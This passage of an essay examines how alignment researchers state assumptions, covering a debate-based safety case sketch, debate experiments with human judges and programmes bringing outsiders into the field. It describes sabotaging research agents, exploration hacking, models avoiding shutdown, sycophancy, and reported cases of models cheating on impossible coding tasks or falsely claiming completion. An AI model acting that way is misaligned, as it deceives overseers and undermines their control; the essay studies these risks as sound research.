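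The participants' records of their assumptions were vague. Some participants wrote assumptions in a separate section of a design document and others in change logs, but they rarely updated either after acting on an assumption. One lead would rewrite an assumption several times until it was a single clear sentence, then forget what it had meant. A few teams used "assumption trackers". According to one participant, these listed each assumption and the person responsible for it but seldom gave the reason for it.

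Only two of the 22 people in the study worked in universities, and Mothilal and colleagues did not set out to study alignment researchers. People who prove theorems are probably more used to listing premises, but the long dispute over completeness suggests that they can also overlook one for years.

### One alignment claim as premises and a target

Mothilal and colleagues turned their findings into a form. The writer states a target and then up to three kinds of premise: how the writer understands the target, why the chosen action was appropriate, and how that action achieves the target. The writer also marks which premises were left implicit. Here is the form applied to a claim: "The new assistant is more helpful, because raters preferred its answers."

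| Part of the form | Entry | Stated in the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | To show that the new assistant is more helpful | Yes |
| Understanding of the target | A helpful answer is one that people prefer when they first read it | No |
| Appropriateness of the action | Comparing answers is a better test than finding out later how users got on | No |
| How the action achieves the target | When raters prefer an answer, they do so because it helps more | No |

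Each unstated premise can be false even if the others are true. In the GPT-4o episode, users probably liked the new version partly because it flattered them, so the premise in the last row was probably false. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean serving a person's later goals would reject the claim even if the raters had made no mistakes. The form separates this disagreement about the meaning of a word from the disagreement about evidence. A similar form could have helped Agre's colleagues when they argued about "planning".

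The table is much easier to fill in after the GPT-4o episode than it would have been before. For example, nothing in the form prompts the writer to ask whether the raters agree with one another. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that their form works only on assumptions somebody has already identified, and they leave evaluating it to later work.

### Lists of assumptions to watch for

A list prepared by someone else can prompt a researcher to look for premises they might not think of when filling in a blank form. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which Adam Shimi wrote in 2022 at the alignment company Conjecture, contains such a list. Shimi took the term "epistemological vigilance" from Pierre Bourdieu, who with two co-authors had borrowed it from the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard to warn sociologists about unexamined premises. In Shimi's example, a researcher asks children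 to sort their games into three preset categories, then treats the result as proof that the categories are right. An experiment that lets a language model answer only "A" or "B" could mislead a researcher about the model's preferences in the same way.

Shimi, who later ran the Refine programme, which taught this habit to newcomers, lists six assumptions that serve most sciences well but may fail in alignment:

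- Boundedness. The designer of a bridge knows roughly how much force it must withstand. Nobody has a useful limit on how powerfully a future AI system could act on the world.
- Direct access. Researchers can usually experiment on the thing they study. In 2022 the systems that worried Shimi did not exist.
- Iteration. The engineers of the Apollo programme tested parts until they stopped breaking. A powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe on the first attempt.
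- Relaxed ergodicity. What a system might do now is a good guide to what it will do later. A system that steers towards unlikely outcomes makes them likely.
- Closedness. Researchers can study a phenomenon apart from its surroundings. But attackers have stolen secrets from computers by measuring their power consumption, which security models usually leave out.
- Newtonian reaction. A system responds to a push in a predictable direction. Tumours can adapt when a treatment blocks one signalling pathway, and an AI system might respond to correction with deception.

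Direct access looks the most different today. Schlatter and colleagues, for instance, could test capable models directly to see whether they avoided shutdown. Researchers can also iterate on failures that people notice and can reverse, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but Shimi never denied this. Experiments have given some support to the warning about Newtonian reaction. For example, few people would have predicted that telling models to cheat would reduce the wider malicious behavior that otherwise came with cheating. Experiments on present systems reveal less about boundedness, ergodicity and closedness, because those worries depend on how strong future systems become.

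All six of Shimi's reasons for doubt refer to optimisation, in which an AI system pushes the world towards some outcome and finds a way round obstacles. A researcher could work through the list without asking whether "strong optimiser" is the right description of the system. If a system is better described as a character with a set of habits, as Anthropic has suggested for language models, someone has to argue separately that it would search for every way round a restriction. Shimi invites readers to defend any of the six assumptions, although Conjecture's own view was that each fails by default.

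Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists assumptions behind the company's own plan. The company expects current methods of building AI to continue, and it does not expect AI's abilities to stop at the human level. It treats the timing of advanced AI as uncertain and allows that AI may speed up its own development. It also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that abilities will not jump suddenly relative to the resources that go into them. Continuity supports testing safety measures on one generation of systems before building the next, so it is close to the assumption about iteration that Shimi distrusts. Readers can find this disagreement quickly because both sides wrote down their assumptions.

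Researchers and developers wrote both of these lists without involving the people their systems would affect. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe where people disagree about it, and they ask developers to create channels through which those people can respond. Gilbert and other colleagues later proposed Reward Reports, in which developers record what a system optimises and what they assume about its effects, then revise the report as they see how the system behaves in use. For example, the maker of a recommender system might write that it expects clicks to reflect enjoyment, and later add users' complaints. Such a report could correct an assumption that developers would never have questioned on their own, but only after release, and only if the people affected can tell what the system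 has done to them.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. The writer starts from the claim that a system is safe in a particular setting and splits it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. In the notation called "claims, arguments, evidence", the writer must also justify each split and list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The result is a large tree of premises and targets.

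The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses unfinished safety cases to plan research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a system that nobody had built. The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question and let the agent run for perhaps 12 hours on work that would take humans one or two weeks. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

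People could not check all this work themselves, so the developers would train the agent through debate. In the original form of debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Examining every argument and counterargument would take far too much work, so the debaters follow a single line of argument and the judge decides only the small question at its end. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game follows a single path through the possible moves but still gives evidence about which player is stronger. They favour a newer version, prover-estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each.

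The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction below some limit, ε.
4. A system with this error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. If a run contains n actions and the error rate is at most ε, the expected number of bad actions is at most n × ε. With 2,000 actions and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, that is 10. If effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions, a typical run is safe. Over 100 runs, though, the same rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that could save them all for one run would have more than enough to sabotage it. UK AISI's research agenda similarly notes that standard learning theory treats failures as random,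 but the worst case is a model that chooses when to fail. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining and on resetting the datacentre to stop errors from accumulating. They list as a defeater the possibility that runs coordinate despite these measures.

### The assumptions behind the debate sketch

The table lists the sketch's main assumptions. Its last column gives the most closely related question from UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a call for research proposals that the institute opened in July 2025.

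| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | Question for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration: the system has tried the strategies that would earn a high reward | It could hold back its best arguments so that training never reinforces them | What protocol would provably prevent this? |
| No obfuscated arguments | A debater could get away with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time | Can a protocol guard against these arguments and still allow counterarguments? |
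| Stability: small changes in the probabilities do not alter the conclusion | Prover-estimator debate would give no answer | Is there a better definition of stability, or a way to make an unstable argument stable? |
| Good human input: judges do not err in a consistent direction | Training would reward wrong answers | Can the estimator block questions that exploit human biases? |
| Low stakes: serious harm takes many bad actions | A few mistakes could be disastrous | None asks this directly |

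Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from their sketch. They left some evidence boxes in the diagram blank, including the one for stability. Another blank box is for the claim that "exploration hacking", in which a system avoids strategies it does not want training to reinforce, is the main thing that could stop training from reaching good play. They call this claim mostly a hunch. The diagram shows which conclusions depend on these two gaps, whereas an ordinary paragraph about limitations might only mention them.

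The sketch handles human error better than the standard preference model. Like users of the Bradley–Terry formula, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but they also make a separate claim about systematic error and say how to test it. For instance, researchers could compare judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, although judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers.

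Writing the argument out also exposed a loose use of the word "honesty". Buhl and colleagues define it as giving correct answers, but an honest person can be mistaken. UK AISI later asked researchers for a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, partly because some questions have no perfect answer, and the existing theorems guarantee nothing about what a debate will produce on those questions.

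Unnoticed assumptions are harder to place in the tree. Buhl and colleagues include a side-claim that their ideal form of debate has no further problems, and they propose to support it with evidence that enough people have looked for problems. Any hidden assumption would make that side-claim false, and an unsuccessful search can make one less likely but cannot rule it out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly written arguments to justify a system after its development. Engineers in established industries instead use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which concerns how to train a system that does not exist yet. But the sketch starts with a training method and describes what would make it safe, so it is unlikely to lead anyone to choose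 a different method.

### From assumptions to grants

In its research agenda, UK AISI planned for its alignment team to break proposals into safety case sketches, find the gaps, and fund specialists from other fields to fill them. The first half of this plan is easy to trace. The call for proposals cites the sketch to support its claim that every existing debate protocol is insufficient in some way, and four of the five assumptions in the table have matching questions.

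UK AISI says that these problems were not new, but that the sketch clarified what researchers needed to solve and what they could take as given. Researchers were already developing prover-estimator debate when the sketch appeared. A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proved that an honest prover can always win with a stable argument made of solvable parts. It also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using comparable computation, even when the argument is obfuscated. These theorems replace a broad assumption about obfuscated arguments with a narrower one about stability, which researchers can study separately.

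In a discussion under the agenda, a member of the team, apparently Geoffrey Irving, wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the problem than before. The same person described a way to weaken the assumption about human judges, which is to suppose that they are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol then checks whether errors on that share could reverse the answer and, if so, reports that it is uncertain. The proposal does not answer a commenter's earlier question about which human errors would not count as systematic in a detailed enough model, and its author admitted that it still assumes a lot about people.

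The link from questions to grants is weaker. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI announced that it had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and that its fund, the Alignment Project, had reached £27 million. Debate was one subject among many. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025), the Canadian version of the call, lists eleven research areas, including cryptography, cognitive science and interpretability. When UK AISI launched the fund, it explained that many of the alignment questions concerned debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked on it, and that this did not make debate more important than other subjects.

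Some of the funded projects relate broadly to the sketch's assumptions. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the statistician John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes a grant to two economists to design interactions between people and AI. None of these descriptions mentions exploration hacking, stability or obfuscated arguments. The descriptions are good evidence that the institute attracted people from other fields, but not that it paid them to fill the gaps in the sketch.

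Several organisations have funded further research on debate. The Australian government's industry department paid for *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) acknowledges support from ARIA, a British research agency. Both organisations belong to the coalition behind the Alignment Project, but neither paper's acknowledgements mention a grant from it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder outside the coalition, supported *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

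A second funding call could have shown whether UK AISI revised its questions as results came in. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute told applicants to expect one in the summer of 2026. It has since said in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Two tests of the human judge

Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people to judge statements about scientific and technical subjects they were unlikely to know well, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between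 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI expert argued for one answer instead, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

Debate therefore helped, although 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. Groups of judges using weighted votes reached 65.3 per cent. UK AISI had suggested trying several judges, so in this case an outside experiment took up one of the institute's ideas.

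The results for AI judges matter to the sketch because Buhl and colleagues plan to use simulated human judges in training. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. These models gave their own judgments rather than imitating people, so the experiment does not test the simulation directly. Still, it suggests that developers should not assume a debate that helps a person will also help a model simulating that person.

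In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic errors in how people judge debates. They wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, either by making them longer or by adding jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

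The effect is large enough to matter, because training would reward a debater for learning these tricks. But the study's design probably exaggerates it in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only the altered debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy, although debate is supposed to rely on opponents doing this. A fairer test would let the opponent reply to the altered speech and would use the prover-estimator version of debate, which the sketch depends on.

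AI developers have less evidence about debate in the cases where they would need it most. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress in training models through debate, but leaves "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers no program can check, for later. Nobody can easily tell whether the judge was right on those tasks.

### Forms filled in without thought

The institute's staff wrote the debate sketch to find its gaps, but people who have to fill in a form may only want to finish it. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Birhane and colleagues found almost no discussion of harm in influential papers from earlier years, so a requirement can change what authors write. It is harder to tell whether it changes their research, because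 a careless answer satisfies the rule as well as a thoughtful one.

Mothilal and colleagues give an example from the report on PaLM 2, Google's language model. One question on a standard form about data workers was whether the developers gave priority to the perspectives of any groups of annotators and, if so, how they sought them out. The answer was "No." Mothilal and colleagues infer three premises from this: that groups are equally represented by default, that doing nothing was the best available action, and that hiring is inclusive when nobody gets priority. But a one-word answer doesn't show whether Google's researchers held all three beliefs or had no view about inclusive hiring and were just trying to complete the form.

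Readers can be just as careless. A lead data scientist told Mothilal and colleagues that when using a language model, the team went straight to the technical documentation and treated the accompanying safety reports as "terms and conditions". Studies of such documents often check only whether developers completed each section, which gives them little reason to do more.

Another participant, a designer who worked with state organisations, described a questionnaire meant to reveal an AI system's risks. Nearly every system turned out to be risky in some way, and the team then had to write a plan to control the risks. Some users objected that a team could propose a horrific system and still pass, as long as it wrote the plan.

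## Bringing in researchers from outside the field

The people who fill in a form about a system's assumptions are usually the ones who made them. Researchers learn as part of their training which questions to skip, and because skipping them helps get more done, they rarely have reason to notice what they left out. Agre kept arriving at the same theory of concept learning until he began to read outside computing.

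Researchers from other disciplines haven't learned to take the field's assumptions for granted. Elliott Thornley, who pointed out the missing premise in the coherence argument, trained as a philosopher. But outsiders bring assumptions of their own, and they may object to one that insiders have good reasons to make. One success doesn't show how often outsiders help, and the best measurements of this come from programmes unrelated to alignment.

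### Social scientists in laboratories

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, first spent 33 months observing an engineering laboratory. According to *Nanotechnology and Society*, he tried to make the researchers aware that they could change their decisions, without pushing them to do so, and one researcher changed several. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)* describes the larger follow-up project, which began in 2009 with $540,000 from the US National Science Foundation. Ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities were each to join two comparable laboratories in different places. Others joined them, and the project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries.

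A study ideally lasted 12 weeks. The visitor regularly took laboratory researchers through a "decision protocol", a set of questions about a choice they were making at the time. They discussed the goal of the work, the problems it had run into, what the researchers could do differently and whom the results might affect. The visitor did not bring a list of ethical topics, and the laboratory researchers decided whether to change anything.

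Many of these researchers did not think they had choices to discuss. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that a laboratory director told one visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." Another participant said at the end of an exercise with the protocol, "I guess this really is a decision!"

According to Fisher's project report, reproduced on Grantome, researchers came to see their work differently in 93 per cent of the studies. They deliberated more about values in 83 per cent and changed their procedures or the direction of their research in 66 per cent.

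These changes varied in importance. In one laboratory, several people went back to wearing lab coats. In another, a researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, and had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. The idea of testing the dry part came up during a session with the protocol, and those tests revealed much more. A third researcher dismissed a conversation about waste disposal as "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to discuss it.

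Federica Lucivero, a philosophy student, came closest to questioning a frame when she noticed that a laboratory was justifying its research with two contradictory visions of its long-term purpose. The director acknowledged that there might be a tension and suggested that the group might soon need to reconsider its agenda.

Visitors were free to ignore the protocol, so the studies can be compared by how much they used it. All 11 studies that made frequent use of it recorded changes in research practice. So did about nine of the 11 that used it occasionally, but none of the eight that did not use it. Because Fisher did not assign the protocol at random, this is weaker evidence for structured questions than it appears. A visitor to a friendly laboratory could probably use the protocol more often and would also see more changes.

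The visitors also recorded the effects of their own visits, and laboratories change their procedures even without visitors. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes three stages used to classify observations in a more recent study in this tradition. At first, the researcher doesn't notice an influence on the research, then becomes aware of it, and may then make a deliberate change. These stages distinguish a change in thinking from a change in practice, but the analyst still has to judge whether the conversation caused either.

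Looking back after a year and a half, a laboratory director said that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought a change lasted only if it was related to what had originally motivated the student's research. If he was right, visitors will have the most trouble with assumptions that a researcher has no personal reason to revisit.

Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein write in *From Affect to Action* that visiting researchers tend to become either adversarial outsiders or co-opted insiders. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, won the trust of a genetics laboratory by becoming good at its experiments. This let her ask better questions, but a visitor who becomes expert enough stops being an outsider.

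### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Few laboratories will take in a social scientist for three months. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a less demanding arrangement that Stanford University tried. Researchers who applied to a large AI funding programme had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive any money.

Applicants wrote a page or more about the risks of their project to society, groups within it and the rest of the world. They also stated principles for reducing those risks and explained how their research design applied them. At least two academics read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. The panel included anthropologists, historians and philosophers as well as computer scientists. It sent comments to every applicant, asked some for a reply, and could recommend that the programme refuse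 the grant.

In its first year the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked the applicants for replies on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Outsiders questioned the formal objective in one of the large projects, a plan for an AI tutor that might learn to maximise students' long-term engagement. The panel pointed out that such a system could raise total engagement, and so earn the most reward, by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out, who most needed help. The researchers replied that their project already aimed to answer this question, and promised to work with experts on educational equity.

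Another of the panel's questions was mistaken. The panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. A researcher explained that sea level does not change more for communities close to an ice sheet, and the panel dropped the question. Outsiders' mistakes do little harm if the outsiders accept correction this easily.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the 35 researchers who led the small projects, and 23 answered. Of these, 58 per cent thought the review had influenced the design of their research. All of them were willing to go through it again, although 37 per cent of those the panel had not asked for a reply would do so only if the funder required it.

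Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. Bernstein and colleagues say that one team changed its guiding research question from well-being in buildings to privacy, but the researcher put it more tentatively: "we might flip our whole research approach". Six others expected the review to influence them later. Another said the panel's comments came too late because the team had already collected its data.

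All of this evidence is self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied because the review appealed to them. Researchers may also speak favorably of the process because their next grant depends on it. Comparing each proposal with the resulting study would be a better test. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) does something similar for conference papers, following those that reviewers flagged on ethical grounds through later resubmissions. It notes that earlier work on ethics review at conferences did not consider whether the reviews shape research.

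The programme kept growing, and by late 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals covering $67 million of research, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the grants. Bias was identified as a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. After the first year, the reviewers had started to list common risks in their instructions because applicants wanted more guidance. The list helps people who have never thought about such risks, but applicants can also learn from it what the panel expects to read, and a panel of outsiders can develop its own assumptions about which risks matter.

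### The call for social scientists in AI safety

Both programmes looked mainly for effects on society, not for errors in a technical model. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked for help with a technical problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the best-known invitation to outsiders in alignment. They were then at OpenAI, working on debate, the training method that UK AISI later put at the centre of a safety case.

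How well debate works depends on the human judge. Irving and Askell suspected that it would help good judges overcome their biases and make bad judges more biased, but they did not know which kind most people are. AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and judges. They wanted social scientists to find out, among other things, how well untrained people judge, whether training helps, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others.

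Irving and Askell's own informal trials showed why they needed help. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could see only a pixel or two. The honest debater usually won. But the judge could also catch the liar by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast, though an AI system might not. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and so believed the dishonest expert. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions the next time.

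*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* invited social scientists into the field but mostly didn't ask them to question its assumptions about human values. The paper defines values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, after suitable correction by reflection. It acknowledges significant uncertainty about this definition, but its experiments are about judges, so they offered little role for an anthropologist who thought that values are not causes of individual choices.

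In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell said that the company was hiring full-time social scientists. Few such jobs followed. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a computational cognitive scientist who had spent years looking for a way to contribute guessed that the field offered zero to two suitable positions a year, all for people who could program and had run large experiments. Someone who applied for one at DeepMind reported that the early stages of the application tested knowledge of neural networks and coding and included no questions about research on people.

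The author was qualified for these jobs but did not want one, having gone into psychology to understand people. Repeating an AI experiment on human participants sounded dull. This may be a common problem, because a job designed around the field's existing questions will put off the people most interested in other questions.

Researchers eventually ran the experiments with AI systems as the debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. Among judges who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after "consultancy", in which a single AI system argued for one answer.

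*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested forms of assistance against a harder baseline, in which people could consult a capable model that had not been assigned a side. The assistance had no overall advantage over this baseline. According to the paper, no known published experiment had shown any such method beating open consultation with a modern frontier model.

Carro and colleagues, whose debates helped people correct false beliefs, also tested whether the benefit carried over to related subjects. Accuracy rose from 50.56 to 58.43 per cent, which they describe as a transfer, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical evidence of one.

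Irving later joined UK AISI, which now offers funding for this subject. AISI's *Cognitive Science* calls for research on how to design evaluations that limit systematic human error. The 2019 paper therefore helped to establish a research topic, and researchers are answering its questions, but it did much less to bring in people who would have asked other questions.

### Refine and PIBBSS

Conjecture's Refine programme looked for researchers with radically different agendas, whom it described as "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds". Adam Shimi, who wrote the "epistemological vigilance" list of assumptions, ran it from August to October 2022. The five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the theory of alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas, writing them up and getting feedback.

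Shimi published the results in *What I Learned Running Refine*. By his own standard, he counted none of the five participants as a success. Two were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

He blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers. He wrote that there was "no way" he would end up with a linguist or a sociologist. Refine was hardly a test of outsiders, since two of the five had already been deeply involved in alignment and two more had thought about it a lot on their own.

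Shimi also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who were ready to start at once, could tolerate working alone, had their own ideas and could learn from mistakes. He regretted that the group had mostly discussed his own theories, including epistemological vigilance, even though the programme was meant to produce new frames. He thought the group should have begun by looking for flaws in models of alignment.

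He decided against a second round, partly because he had come to doubt the goal. He argued that training people to find new directions leaves the hard part to them. He also thought SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was doing a great job. A commenter replied that MATS recruited almost entirely from the same communities and matched each newcomer with an established mentor, which makes it unlikely to produce radically different agendas.

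In a later discussion, another commenter argued that Shimi's standard was too harsh, because even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction. Success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach. The commenter also thought three months was too short. Arithmetic supports the first point, since even if one participant in five succeeded on average, a group of five would have no successes about a third of the time.

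A reply suggested asking established alignment thinkers whether participants were on their way to promising new directions. Refine had planned something similar, and five established researchers had agreed to assess some of the work. They could recognise a good idea expressed in familiar terms, but Agre's experience suggests that they might miss it if the terms were unfamiliar.

The PIBBSS fellowship brings researchers who study intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems to work on alignment. Shimi, who organised another programme, said PIBBSS had recruited a more diverse group than his, but that even PIBBSS had trouble with the fields most different from alignment, such as the social sciences. His remark was brief, and he did not say whether the trouble was in finding researchers from those fields, choosing them or helping them to contribute.

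The cognitive scientist who had looked for a job understood PIBBSS to want mathematically minded people in social science. If so, the fellowship would select the outsiders who most resembled the field's existing researchers. The same author doubted that recruiting even these people was worthwhile and preferred to recruit from mathematics and theory. The author would need to see more leading alignment researchers with social science backgrounds to reconsider. But it is hard for social scientists to reach that level when the field offers them so few positions.

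### AFFINE's month of discussion

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, tried to remove the pressure to produce results. Its organisers believe that alignment researchers still cannot state their central problems properly. They blame funding and status, which reward work that others can easily assess, and training programmes that expect output within months. Newcomers under that pressure have to accept someone else's framing and start solving problems within it.

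Thirty people attended. Mentors gave talks, including Abram Demski, who had helped write the critique of the boundary between agent and world. But participants learned mostly from one another, using an app where they could offer to explain a subject. At first they did not believe that nobody would judge their output, and they kept trying to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright not to attempt anything they could make much progress on in a month.

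Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

These ratings come from people who chose to attend and enjoyed the month, and a month is too soon to judge long-term productivity. The ratings also don't measure whether anybody found a new frame. The organisers say they cannot measure how freely people thought, and point instead to the number of whiteboards participants filled. Refine is a reason for caution, because all five of its participants also said they would highly recommend it.

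Most of AFFINE's participants had a background in science, technology or mathematics, so the seminar was not a much better test of bringing in outsiders than Refine was. Some participants came from AI governance and public communication. The organisers first considered their presence a flaw in a theory seminar, but later decided to invite more such people because these participants had found the seminar unusually useful. That is little evidence of what they contributed to the theory.

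### Whether AI can question a frame

AFFINE's organisers have another reason to train people in this skill. They expect AI to keep improving faster at research within a frame, where success is easy to check and reward, than at finding the right question. Progress would then depend on people who can find the right question. As evidence, the organisers cite their own experience and that of Demski, who felt that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" in letting him keep making progress. These reports are about how much the models help with technical work, and don't compare that with how well the models question a problem.

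*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed argument. It contrasts "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. Human approval is a poor training signal for some fuzzy tasks, because people are wrong about them in consistent ways. The paper mentions the physicists who believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible "aether". A system trained to get those physicists' approval would presumably have learned the same mistake.

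Up to this point they support AFFINE's claim, but they expect a different future. They think that at a later stage of automation, AI agents will propose new research paradigms and new measures of success, increasingly using concepts that people do not recognise. People would then have to assess work they could not have done themselves, as a funding body does. On this account, there could be many new frames but nobody able to judge which are good.

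Bowkis and colleagues also worry that AI researchers will share assumptions more than human ones do, because many copies of a model have the same training. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system is safe. If all ten rely on the assumption, found in Anthropic's persona account, that a language model is best understood as playing a character, they could all be wrong together. Human outsiders are valuable because their mistakes are less likely to match the field's.

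But the paper also predicts that AI systems will make "alien" mistakes, unlike those people make. For example, an AI system that writes a test for scheming might give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A system that makes unfamiliar mistakes might also notice something that everyone trained in the field has missed.

There is a little evidence about how models respond to flawed questions. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples. A good programmer would have said that the task was impossible. But developers know which of these tasks are impossible, so they can train models to say so. Training a model to reject a bad research question is harder when the researchers grading its answers think the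 question is good.

Some people expect the skill to develop anyway. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the suggestion that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other kinds of task. Models already write well, for instance, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily judge writing, so developers could train that ability directly. AI systems might also help people to question a frame without questioning it themselves, much as debate helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. But the experimenters knew the right answers, and the debaters did not have to find a question that nobody had asked.

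Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on research that people completed after the systems' training data ends. Critics could use the same method to test whether a model can find a frame's hidden assumptions. They could give it the papers on coherence that appeared before Thornley's 2023 essay, ask which premises the argument needs, and check whether its answer includes completeness. The model must not have been trained on the essay or the discussion that followed, so testing a current system fairly would require a newer dispute. The critics could also give the same papers to an economist and a sociologist who had never worked on alignment, and compare the answers.

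## Whether research directions have changed

Naming a missing premise doesn't oblige anyone to stop relying on it. Even when a field changes after a critique, the critique may not be the cause. Agre could not tell whether interactionist AI had spread because of his arguments or because the American military wanted autonomous robots. Anyone who claims that a critique changed a field should be able to show three things:

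1. Researchers credit the critique and explain what they did differently because of it. A citation alone is weak evidence, since authors can cite a critique in their introduction and carry on as before.
2. The field's definitions, data, objectives or budgets changed afterwards, in the direction the critique recommended.
3. Other causes, such as commercial need, new capabilities or a public scandal, explain the change less well.

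Research on fairness in machine learning is a good first case because its best-known critique appeared in 2019, and several groups have since tallied the practices in the field's papers.

### Five traps in fairness research

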